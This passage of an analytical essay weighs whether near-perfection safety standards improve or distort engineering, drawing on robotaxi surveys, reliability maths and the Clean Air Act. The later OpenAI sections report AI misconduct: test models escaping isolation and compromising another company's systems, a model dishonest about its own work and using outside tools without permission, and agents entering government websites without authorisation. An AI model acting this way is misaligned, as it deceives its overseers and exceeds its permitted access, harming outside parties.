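# Whether Demanding Near-Perfection from AI Improves or Distorts Safety Engineering

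## What counts as near-perfect, and how much safety people ask of machines

Engineers, regulators and the public disagree about how safe an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to be before people rely on it. The question is old in aviation and now comes up for cars, medical software and chatbots. A human-parity standard requires a system to be at least as safe as a stated human benchmark, such as the average driver. Under a near-perfection standard, regulators accept almost no serious failures, whatever the human failure rate. Supporters of near-perfection say it forces engineers to produce rigorous evidence. Critics say it leads developers to hide failures, makes systems overcautious and delays their benefits. Most research on what the public wants concerns automated vehicles, which drive themselves without a human ready to take over.

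A case from November 2026 shows the disagreement over how safe machines should be. Waymo runs robotaxis, automated vehicles that carry paying passengers. Nusca (2026) reported in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that the company says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, yet California had just barred them from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told *Fortune* that people who get into such a car expect it "to work perfectly". "We shouldn't," Reimer added. Reimer also said that people want robots to be better than humans, and that an automated vehicle has "gotta be magnitudes safer". These two demands differ, because a car could be a hundred times safer than a human driver and still not work perfectly.

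### Terms

Safety assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Developers often gather this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a robotaxi would specify the roads, speeds and weather it covers, and the company would have to redo it to add freeways. Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a design meets its safety rules. An airliner needs certification before it carries passengers, while most AI software reaches the public without any. All of this work depends on someone having decided how safe the system must be.

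### A scale of standards

The least demanding standard in common use is that a machine should do better than the average human. For driving this is a low bar, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses a harder benchmark, a careful and competent human. Both standards require machines to match a human, and the choice of human matters a good deal. In *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, McNeilly, a business school professor, proposes the "Best Available Human Option", meaning whoever would realistically do the job given the time and money available. For a dispute among neighbours over the cost of repaving a road, McNeilly judged that a lawyer would cost too much and asked an AI system instead. McNeilly exempts air safety, nuclear power, some medical procedures and criminal sentencing from the argument.

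The next standard is a multiple of human safety, such as five or ten times as safe, which tightens if human drivers improve. After that comes a fixed, tiny probability of failure that doesn't depend on human performance. The best-known example is aviation's target of about one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition, meaning a failure expected to cause multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft. The strictest standard is no serious incidents. It doesn't adjust for how much a system is used, so ten cars may meet it for years while ten thousand identical cars break it within weeks. Near-perfection, as defined above, covers the last two standards.

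An example with round numbers shows how much these standards differ. Suppose that each year a country's drivers cover 3 trillion miles and 40,000 people die on its roads, which is close to the US figures. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 100 billion hours of driving. Suppose also that careful and competent drivers would cause 16,000 deaths over the same distance. That figure is invented, since the real one depends on who counts as careful. Finally, suppose an automated system replaces every driver and causes 12,000 deaths a year.

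| Standard | Deaths a year it allows | The system with 12,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average human | fewer than 40,000 | passes |
| As good as a careful and competent human | 16,000 | passes |
| Five times as safe as the average human | 8,000 | fails |
| One death per billion hours of driving | 100 | fails |
| No serious incident | 0 | fails |

The system would save 28,000 lives a year but fail three of the five standards. The widest gap between neighbouring rates is between 8,000 deaths and 100. One death per billion hours would make driving 400 times as safe as it is with average human drivers, far safer than most people have in mind when they ask for a "much safer" car.

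### Outcomes and evidence

The standards in the table are all standards for outcomes, which limit how often a system may do harm. A standard for evidence sets what a developer must show, and to whom, before anyone accepts that the system will meet that limit. Regulators can tighten either standard without the other. For example, they could require a car to be only as safe as a human driver but insist on independently audited data from every road type. They could also set a limit of one failure in a billion hours and accept the manufacturer's unverified claim that the system meets it.

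California's freeway order stays in force until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A good average safety record across all roads is not enough to show this, because construction zones make up a small part of the miles they drive.

Jack Stilgoe found a similar division among the people who build and study these cars. Stilgoe's 50 interviews for *How can we know a self-driving car is safe?* (2021) revealed two main ways of talking about safety. People who spoke of "safety-in-numbers" treated safety as an evident property of the technology and offered metrics to reassure the public. Those who spoke of "safety-by-design" started from how hard it is to assure safety and saw the technology as a problem from the outset. Developers had no settled method either. RAND's *Safe Enough* began in 2019, when Uber's self-driving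 unit asked the research organisation which approaches could establish that automated vehicles are acceptably safe, and which groups each approach appealed to.

### Asking for a multiple without naming one

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, indirectly measured what safety outcomes the public expects of these vehicles. Interviewers recruited people in Chinese parks, shopping malls and bus stations and randomly assigned them to two groups. The final sample, after exclusions, was 499 people. One group judged the risks of human-driven traffic. The other read a description of self-driving vehicles and judged the same risks in a future where those vehicles handled daily transport. Each person rated a series of death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people a year to 1 in 10 million, on a four-level scale from "never accept" to "fully accept".

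The share of people who accept a risk falls as the risk becomes more frequent, roughly in line with the logarithm of the frequency. The researchers fitted a line for each group and then read the lines backwards. If *f*<sub>H</sub>(*p*) is the death rate that a share *p* of respondents accepts from human drivers, and *f*<sub>S</sub>(*p*) the rate that the same share accepts from self-driving vehicles, then the implied demand is

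*k* = *f*<sub>H</sub>(*p*) / *f*<sub>S</sub>(*p*).

For deaths, *k* was between four and five. Half the survey's respondents hoped for a much stricter standard, a risk about a hundredth of the current one or lower.

A later paper by Liu, Wang and Vincent, *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, explains where the stricter figure comes from. It reanalysed the Chinese answers and repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The average multiple for deaths was 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea; for injuries it was 2.4 and 4.0. China had about 188 road deaths a year per million people at the time. Half of the Chinese respondents would accept 0.5 per million from self-driving vehicles, which is 376 times as safe as the actual roads. But half would accept only 2.1 per million from human drivers, which is about 90 times as safe. Most of the apparent demand for near-perfect machines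 is therefore a wish for far safer roads, whoever is driving, and only the remaining factor of about four applies to machines in particular.

The same team tested the four-to-five figure directly. They asked 120 young Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver, and compared the answers with those of an earlier group who had judged a human-driven taxi of average safety. Willingness to ride, on a ten-point scale, was 5.58 for the self-driving taxi and 6.04 for the human-driven one, a difference that could be due to chance. For a self-driving taxi of average safety, it had been 4.64. Fear and dread remained clearly higher for the safer self-driving taxi than for the human-driven one, at 5.36 against 3.51. The result is consistent with the four-to-five figure, but the sample was too small and too young to establish it. None of the samples was representative,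 and the survey method requires people to distinguish one in a million from one in ten million, which many find difficult.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

In three studies reported in *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 4,566 Americans to put a number on the safety they require. In the first, 1,745 people from a nationally representative panel used a slider to mark the lowest level of safety at which they would accept a ride, half for a self-driving car and half for a human ride-share driver. Zero meant the accident rate of the average driver and 100 meant no accidents. Only 11% said they would ride in an automated vehicle that was 10% safer than the average driver.

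The same people also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. In Inverse's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Bonnefon explained that a car slightly safer than the average driver is less safe than anyone who drives much better than average, and most people think they do. If only 2% of drivers placed themselves below average, only 2% would want the car. Consistent with this, whether respondents rated themselves above a given level of safety was a better predictor of their willingness to ride in a car that safe than age or gender was.

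Some of these drivers may have been right that they were safer than average, because a few very bad drivers can raise the mean accident rate above most people's. The slider also didn't let anyone report being worse than average. The second study, with 896 people, therefore asked for a percentile, since only half of all drivers can be above the 50th. The median respondent claimed the 76th percentile. At most levels of safety, people were also less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe taxi driver.

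The third study tried to lower people's opinion of their own driving. The researchers told half of 1,925 online workers that most people overrate themselves, and gave driving as an example. The average self-rating fell from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. Participants then asked for less safety from human drivers, but the safety they demanded from automated vehicles did not change significantly. Overrating one's own driving is therefore associated with demanding more safety from automated vehicles, but does not clearly cause it. The researchers concede that making people doubt their own driving may not make the cars more attractive.

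In this last study, participants on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a machine to be safer than 79%. A machine that met this demand would be about as safe as a careful, competent human driver, which is well short of near-perfection, though the paper's subtitle calls such demands "extreme". People who want a fixed multiple of human safety and people who want a good driver's percentile may be expressing much the same feeling on different scales, but an answer on one scale can't be converted into an answer on the other.

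### Trust after a mistake

These surveys describe machines that nobody has yet seen fail. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined what happens after people see a machine fail, in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the basic version, participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 results from the model, some saw 15 of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Then everyone chose whether the model's predictions or their own would decide a cash bonus of up to ten dollars. Other versions used a different forecasting task, or another person's predictions in place of the participant's.

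The model was more accurate than humans throughout. Human predictions had 15 to 29% more error on the student task, and 90 to 97% more when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model make predictions, including errors, chose it less often than people who had not. Among those who watched both the model and a human, 83% saw the model outperform the human, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose it. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing human errors significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four experiments that tested this.

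Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, points to evidence that even people who expected both an algorithm and a human to make mistakes tolerated the algorithm's smaller ones less than the human's larger ones. This is evidence against the idea that people punish a machine's errors because they had thought it infallible. Logg (2019) notes that the 2015 paper tested the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although many writers cite it as if it showed how often people use algorithms in general. Logg's own experiments found that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement.

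If the effect carries over to cars, the public could become more demanding as robotaxis spread, because more people would see them make mistakes even while the crash rate fell. This is a guess based on experiments that involved small bonuses and forecasts nobody could get exactly right. Shariff and colleagues also warn of "betrayal aversion". In the research they cite, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They conclude that carmakers who promise safety may make each crash look like a broken promise. In Nusca, Reimer similarly advises companies to be open about what the cars cannot do and about the remote staff who help them.

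### The polls of 2025 and 2026

Recent polls have used simpler questions and larger samples. The most useful is YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 American adults in May. Asked which is currently safer to ride in, 65% chose a car driven by an average person and 7% a driverless car. When the human driver was "you", the figures were 72% and 8%, so people's confidence in their own driving added only seven points. Gallup likewise found that nearly six in ten Americans said roads would be safest if all or most vehicles had human operators, and Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming for Everyone Else* reports that 6% in that poll favoured entirely driverless roads.

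These answers do not show that people demand near-perfection, because most respondents think the cars fail even the lowest standard on the scale. Someone who would ride in a car slightly safer than the average driver, but who does not believe Waymo's figures, gives a pollster the same answer as someone who wants no crashes at all. Better evidence could change the first person's mind but would do little to change the second's.

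Americans' trust in self-driving cars has changed little. The motorists' association AAA found in 2025 that 13% of American adults would trust one, compared with 9% in 2024 and 15% in 2022, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. In August 2025, 78% of adults polled by YouGov (2025) said they would choose a taxi with a human driver if cost and convenience were equal, and 9% chose a driverless one. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that comfort with robotaxis fell over those years while comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose, which is hard to explain by a general dislike of machines in control.

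YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Among Londoners polled for the Greater London Authority, 42% opposed automated passenger vehicles and 29% supported them. Their most common worry, at 48%, was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies.

In the May 2026 YouGov survey, 71% of Americans wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6% wanted less. Ardary (2026) reported in *Poll* that Texans backed the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. In a national survey by UT Austin, three in four people thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI, and as many wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. None of these results specifies how safe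 the cars should be. More regulation could mean a stricter limit on crashes, or equally inspections, published data or a clear rule about who pays, and most of those are demands for evidence and accountability.

### What people say and what they do

Risk researchers have long had two ways to find out what risks people will accept. With the revealed-preference method, which Chauncey Starr proposed in 1969, they look at the risks people already live with and assume that society has struck a roughly sensible balance between risk and benefit. With the expressed-preference method, which Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues developed in 1978, they ask people directly. The two methods give very different results for driving. The Chinese respondents described above lived with roads about 90 times as deadly as the level that half of them would accept from human drivers. People put up with that risk because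 they need to travel, so their behavior does not prove that they approve of it.

Another problem with questionnaires about automated vehicles is that few respondents have used one. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports, from a survey of 5,119 adults, that 40% of those who had ridden in one said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. We can't tell from a single survey whether riding reassured people or whether people who were already comfortable were more likely to ride. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had used a driverless ride service, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

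What people do can also move in the opposite direction from their opinions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of the company declined in 2026 while more of them considered using it. Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week. Shariff and colleagues warn that their own thresholds concern a hypothetical future and that consumers may behave quite differently. A survey that leaves out price and waiting time is weak evidence of how many people would ride at a given level of safety. It is more useful for comparisons, such as whether people ask more of a machine than of a human in the same situation, and the studies mostly agree on that question.

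Stated opinion matters more for regulation than for sales, because people who will never book a robotaxi still cross the street in front of one and can vote on the rules for them. In the May 2026 YouGov survey, 61% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to encounter at a crosswalk, while 11% thought a driverless car was. The survey also found that 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town, while 31% supported it.

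## The case that very high standards produce better engineering

Many people who want strict safety standards for AI think the case for them is obvious. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a new model that had done badly in its safety tests. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this" and said that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes a more commercial argument in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane writes that safety "does not stand in the way of progress", because people and governments won't adopt a technology they don't trust.

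In *Make AI Safe or Make Safe AI?*, written for UNESCO in 2024, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasts adding safeguards to an existing system with designing a system whose safety its developers can demonstrate. If regulators require that demonstration and today's designs can't provide it, companies have to look for other designs, which on this view is why the standard is useful.

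### How a strict limit changes the work

In the earlier example based on US roads, human drivers cause about one death per 2.5 million hours. A large robotaxi company that only has to match that rate could count deaths, divide by hours and compare, without understanding why its cars crash. This doesn't work for a limit of one death per billion hours, because a fleet that just meets the limit and drives a million hours a year would average one death every thousand years. The engineers instead have to list hazards, such as a blinded camera or a child stepping out from behind a van, and give each one a share of the permitted risk. If they find 200 hazards and divide the risk equally, each may cause one death per 200 billion hours.

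Hardly any single component is that reliable, so the engineers add a second safeguard for when the first one fails. Suppose an obstacle detector has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. Two detectors that failed independently would both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But real detectors may run the same software or face the same low sun. Reliability engineers allow for this with a "beta factor", *β*, the share of failures that have a common cause. If each detector fails with probability *λ*, then

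*P*(both fail) ≈ *βλ* + ((1 − *β*)*λ*)².

With *β* at 1%, the pair fails about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as two independent detectors would. That meets a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, but not one in 50 million. Adding a third copy of the same detector would hardly help. To meet the stricter limit, the engineers would have to cut common causes from 1% of failures to about 0.01%, perhaps by replacing one detector with a different type of sensor that runs different software.

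A strict limit also changes how a company interprets an accident. At the average human rate, a fleet that drives a million hours has a 33% chance of at least one death (1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>), so managers can blame a death on bad luck. At one death per billion hours, the chance is 0.1%, so a death in that time is strong evidence of a mistake in the safety case, and the engineers have to find it. They also have more reason to study near misses, which are common enough to learn from before anyone dies. Airlines routinely study near misses, and few forms of transport have a better safety record.

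The argument also rests on competition. Safety work takes time, so a company that skips it can release first, and its rivals lose customers unless they skip it too. A rule that binds every company removes that advantage, which one company's promise can't do. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine AI companies have safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they must take extra precautions. But each company writes its own policy and can change it. Lehane concedes that leading labs "largely set their own rules" and asks Congress for mandatory ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for government interventions that "shift incentives".

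A company that asks for regulation may have other motives, since a costly rule can keep smaller competitors out. OpenAI responds that the rules should apply only to the few labs with the most capable systems. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the Science Media Centre that outside evaluation has to work without companies "capturing regulation for their benefit".

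### Why ask more of machines than of people

All of this could also apply to a human-parity standard if the human benchmark were high enough, and for driving it is higher than many people assume. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the US figure of about one death per 100 million miles and assumes that drivers make 100 decisions a mile, which gives one fatal decision in ten billion. The essay compares this with a text-generating model that was 99.997% reliable, and so failed about 300,000 times as often. Machine learning tests at the time mostly measured average performance and couldn't detect very rare failures. For example, a well-known test of handwriting recognition had only 10,000 images.

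Commenters objected that few driving decisions are a matter of life and death, because drivers can correct most mistakes with their next decision. Others gave part of the credit to the designers of roads and cars. The essay is four years old, and Waymo's figures suggest that its cars now have fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers where they operate. Still, the estimate shows that developers who aim only to match human drivers on deaths already need most of the methods described above. This supports high standards but weakens the case for setting them above human performance.

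#### Flaws that a whole fleet shares

One reason to go further is that every car in a fleet may run the same software and so share the same flaws. Suppose each of 10,000 cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing on a given day. If the crashes are independent, the fleet averages one a day and almost never has more than five. If they all come from a single flaw that some rare condition triggers in every car at once, the fleet has 10,000 crashes on one day in 10,000 and none on the other days. The average is the same, but with *N* cars the variance is *N* times as large. Hospitals that can treat the victims of one crash a day would be overwhelmed by 10,000 crashes at once.

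Real flaws fall between these extremes, and software fixes also reach the whole fleet. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. It had already corrected the fault with an update, whereas human drivers would each have had to learn to avoid such barriers. The argument is therefore strongest for flaws that could cause harm in many places before anyone can send out a fix. Copies of an AI system can also affect one another. Baronchelli points to research in which the behaviour of interacting AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, depended on the size of the group, which testing one agent alone would not have revealed.

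#### People who did not choose the risk

Robotaxis put pedestrians at risk as well as the passengers who chose to ride. Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those that others impose on them. AI agents can also put people at risk who have never used them. OpenAI reports that during its internal cybersecurity tests, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models.

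Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a better average than human drivers is not enough, because the average can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Human drivers also endanger pedestrians without asking them, but automated vehicles could kill more pedestrians even while reducing total deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers kill 32,000 vehicle occupants and 8,000 pedestrians a year, and that automated vehicles would kill 10,000 of each. Total deaths would fall by half, but 2,000 more pedestrians would die, and many of them would have had nothing to gain from the cars.

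Koopman and the law professor William Widen also argue that a good average safety record does not excuse negligent driving in a particular crash. A human who runs a red light and kills someone can't excuse it by citing years of safe driving, and Koopman and Widen would hold a manufacturer to the same rule. This is a strong argument against relying on averages alone, but it doesn't justify demanding near-perfection. A car could drive as carefully as a competent person, harm no group more than human drivers do, and still have crashes that nobody could have avoided.

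#### Failures that nobody can undo

Engineers usually learn from failures in service. After a crash, investigators find the cause, and engineers correct it in the next version. This isn't possible if a failure destroys the ability to make corrections, which is Russell's concern about losing control of AI systems more capable than people. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index, Russell asked companies to prove that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". Russell complained that companies instead admit to risks of one in ten or even one in three.

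An annual limit of one in 100 million is less extreme than it looks. If losing control of AI killed all eight billion people, that risk would mean an average of 80 deaths a year, and a risk of one in ten would mean 800 million. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year. The comparison with reactors is loose, since the US nuclear regulator's benchmark for serious core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. But core damage would also kill far fewer people than the disaster Russell has in mind.

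Showing that the risk is so low is a separate and difficult problem. *Humans are very reliable agents* ends with a related worry, that commercial pressure might produce AI systems that almost always behave safely but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. Much depends on whether the loss of control would be permanent. Someone who expects that people could switch off or repair a misbehaving system will see no reason to treat it differently from a crash. If the loss would be permanent, even one occurrence is too many, and a good record so far is weak evidence about the risk from a more capable system.

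### The Clean Air Act of 1970

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is the best-known case of a rule set beyond existing technology. It required carmakers to cut new cars' emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% by the 1975 model year, and emissions of nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. No mass-produced car could meet these limits. Edmund Muskie, the senator who led work on the bill, told the Senate that Congress should decide "what the public interest requires to protect the health of persons", even if the technology did not yet exist. Companies faced fines of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules.

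The carmakers missed the original deadlines. The Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to grant a one-year extension. The agency refused to do so in 1972, but the carmakers sued, an appeals court told it to reconsider, and it granted the extension in 1973. It also set interim limits, strict enough that most 1975 cars had a catalytic converter, which turns harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Congress postponed the full limits in 1974, during the oil crisis, and the EPA postponed them again in 1975. In 1977 Congress wrote a new timetable and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides.

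| Pollutant | 90% cut, in grams per mile | Original model year | When the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some cars until 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | phased in from 1994, after a looser limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

The full cuts therefore came five to eighteen years late, but the EPA now describes new cars as about 99% cleaner than 1970 models for common pollutants. Because lead ruins catalytic converters, the rule also helped end the use of leaded petrol.

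Carmakers probably wouldn't have done this as quickly without the law. In 1969 they had settled a US Justice Department suit accusing them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. Volvo sold cars with advanced converters in California from the 1977 model year, but the European Community didn't adopt limits that in effect required converters on all new petrol cars until the early 1990s. In the meantime, manufacturers that already had the technology left it off most of the cars they sold in Europe. Japan applied a nitrogen oxide limit from 1978 that was close to the one the US had postponed, though it used a different test. American carmakers could probably have met the original limit well before 1994.

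This is good evidence that a demanding rule with a credible penalty can speed up engineering. It is weaker evidence for demanding near-perfection, because a 90% cut leaves a tenth of the pollution, and regulators relaxed the timetable whenever it threatened to halt production. Chemists had also been working on catalytic converters since the 1950s, so the law hastened the development of a known idea. The biggest difference from AI is that a laboratory can measure a car's exhaust in a single test, so the EPA could have caught a carmaker's false claim of compliance within a day. No comparable test exists for a failure that should occur once in a billion hours.

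### OpenAI's thresholds and its shelved model

OpenAI's actions in 2026 show how strict standards affect work inside an AI company. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits it not to deploy models with "High" capabilities in certain dangerous areas until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and requires safeguards during development as well for models with "Critical" capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

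In its safety overview of the finished model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports adding measures including stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions of the model, and monitoring of everything the model did, including its written reasoning. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests how well the model does what people want and could block its use inside the company. This is close to the process that supporters of strict standards describe. The company had set a threshold in advance, couldn't show that the model was below it, and added independent safeguards. It might have done some of this without the threshold, because AI models had recently escaped from their test environments, but the written rule made it harder to wait for proof of danger.

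OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), but withdrew it on 28 September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help but worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which Jain called "extremely high" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

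Without any safety standard, OpenAI would probably have released the model, since it was more capable and nearly ready. Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. But stopping the release did not require an extremely high standard. The model had regressed from its predecessor, so requiring each model to be at least as honest and as careful about permission as the last would have been enough. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

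It is also unclear how much the decision improved the engineering. OpenAI said it would focus on the safety of future models, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, only weeks later in mid-November. Barez warned the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Baronchelli, who supported the decision, said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Barez also wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend on a company's voluntary process.

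OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it withdrew the model. In it, the company says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misbehaviour. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

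OpenAI paused its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. By November, safety cases had become part of OpenAI's process. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by the company, describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

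No regulator had ordered any of this. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its own models had misbehaved, so the incidents may have changed its engineering as much as the standard did. OpenAI says the new requirements are slowing its releases. The requirements set no numerical limit like Russell's, and the company's leaders still decide what counts as safe enough. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

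## The case that demanding near-perfection distorts engineering

Critics of near-perfection argue that a safety standard can be so strict that it leaves people less safe. They make four claims, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others. First, while regulators wait for a near-perfect machine, people go on using the more dangerous thing it would replace. Second, companies that expect punishment for any failure have a reason to hide failures. Third, developers who bear the losses from accidents but not from needless caution build machines that are too cautious. Fourth, when nobody can observe whether a system meets its target, effort moves from reducing risk to producing documents.

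The best-known advocates write about cars. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argued in a *New York Times* essay in December 2025 that Waymo's data were strong enough to act on. He compared them to a clinical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to keep giving patients a placebo. His *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) adds that people expect flawless machines but accept deaths caused by human drivers as a cost of travel. Libertarian and free-market writers agree, including John Stossel in Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026). National Law Review's *How Perfect Will AI Need to Be?* (2021) extends the argument to AI in hiring and medicine, and argues that regulators should compare it with current practice instead of an ideal. Economists have worked out how strict rules can backfire, while most of the evidence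 about paperwork comes from a judge and a safety engineer who both favour strict safety work.

### The cost of waiting

In the earlier example, an automated system able to replace every driver would save 28,000 lives a year. A year's delay loses far fewer at first, since a company able to carry 1% of traffic would save only about 280. But if a delay at the start makes every later stage of the expansion a year late, the losses over the whole transition add up to 28,000 lives. These deaths attract little attention because they happen in ordinary crashes. Slotkin puts US crash deaths at about 115 a day, which is now a little high. Defant (2026) cites an early official estimate of 36,640 deaths for 2025, or about 100 a day, in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*.

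The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* calls this reasoning "a straightforward moral arithmetic". The arithmetic works only if a safer machine already exists. The *National Law Review* article complained in 2021 that nobody talked about the 30,000 lives that automated vehicles could have saved the year before, but no company then had cars that could have replaced America's drivers. The evidence is much better now. Slotkin reports, using Waymo's own figures, that over more than 220 million miles the company's cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* reports that in July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police.

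Deaths are harder to compare. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) replied directly to Slotkin's first essay. By then, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, neither of which Waymo directly caused. American drivers average about 80 million miles per death, so Waymo's rate was slightly higher. But two crashes are too few to settle the comparison, because they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a seventh of the human rate to more than four times it. Koopman told Zipper that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles, and Waymo's director of safety research agreed that the mileage was too low to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

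Zipper also objects to what the numbers leave out. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, pointed out that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less and chose which data to release. Robotaxis may also lead people to travel more by car, in which case deaths per mile could fall faster than deaths per person. These would be reasons to ask for better evidence even if the cars only had to match human drivers. Some of the delay that critics blame on perfectionism therefore comes from uncertainty about whether the cars even match human drivers.

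Other delays have little to do with safety. Steven Greenhut of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to state laws that require a driver in every vehicle, and says many legislators are allied with unions worried about jobs. A driverless car could not meet that requirement no matter how good its crash record was. Greenhut also says California acted fairly quickly for its bureaucracy when it let Waymo expand into 12 more counties in August 2026.

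### Why punishment can reward silence

Suppose a company finds a fault in its cars that nobody outside has noticed. If it reports the fault, it pays a penalty *P*, made up of fines, lost customers and bad publicity. If it stays silent, there is a probability *d* that the fault comes out anyway, and the company then pays *P* plus an extra penalty *E* for hiding it. Silence costs less on average when

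*d*(*P* + *E*) < *P*, which is the same as *P* > *dE* / (1 − *d*).

A company that hides a fault might have a 10% chance of being caught and, if caught, pay $20 million on top of the penalty for the fault itself. If the fault carries a $1 million penalty, reporting it costs $1 million and hiding it costs $2.1 million on average, so the company reports it. If public anger raises the penalty for the same fault to $10 million, reporting it costs $10 million and hiding it costs only $3 million on average. The company now has a financial reason to hide a fault it would previously have disclosed.

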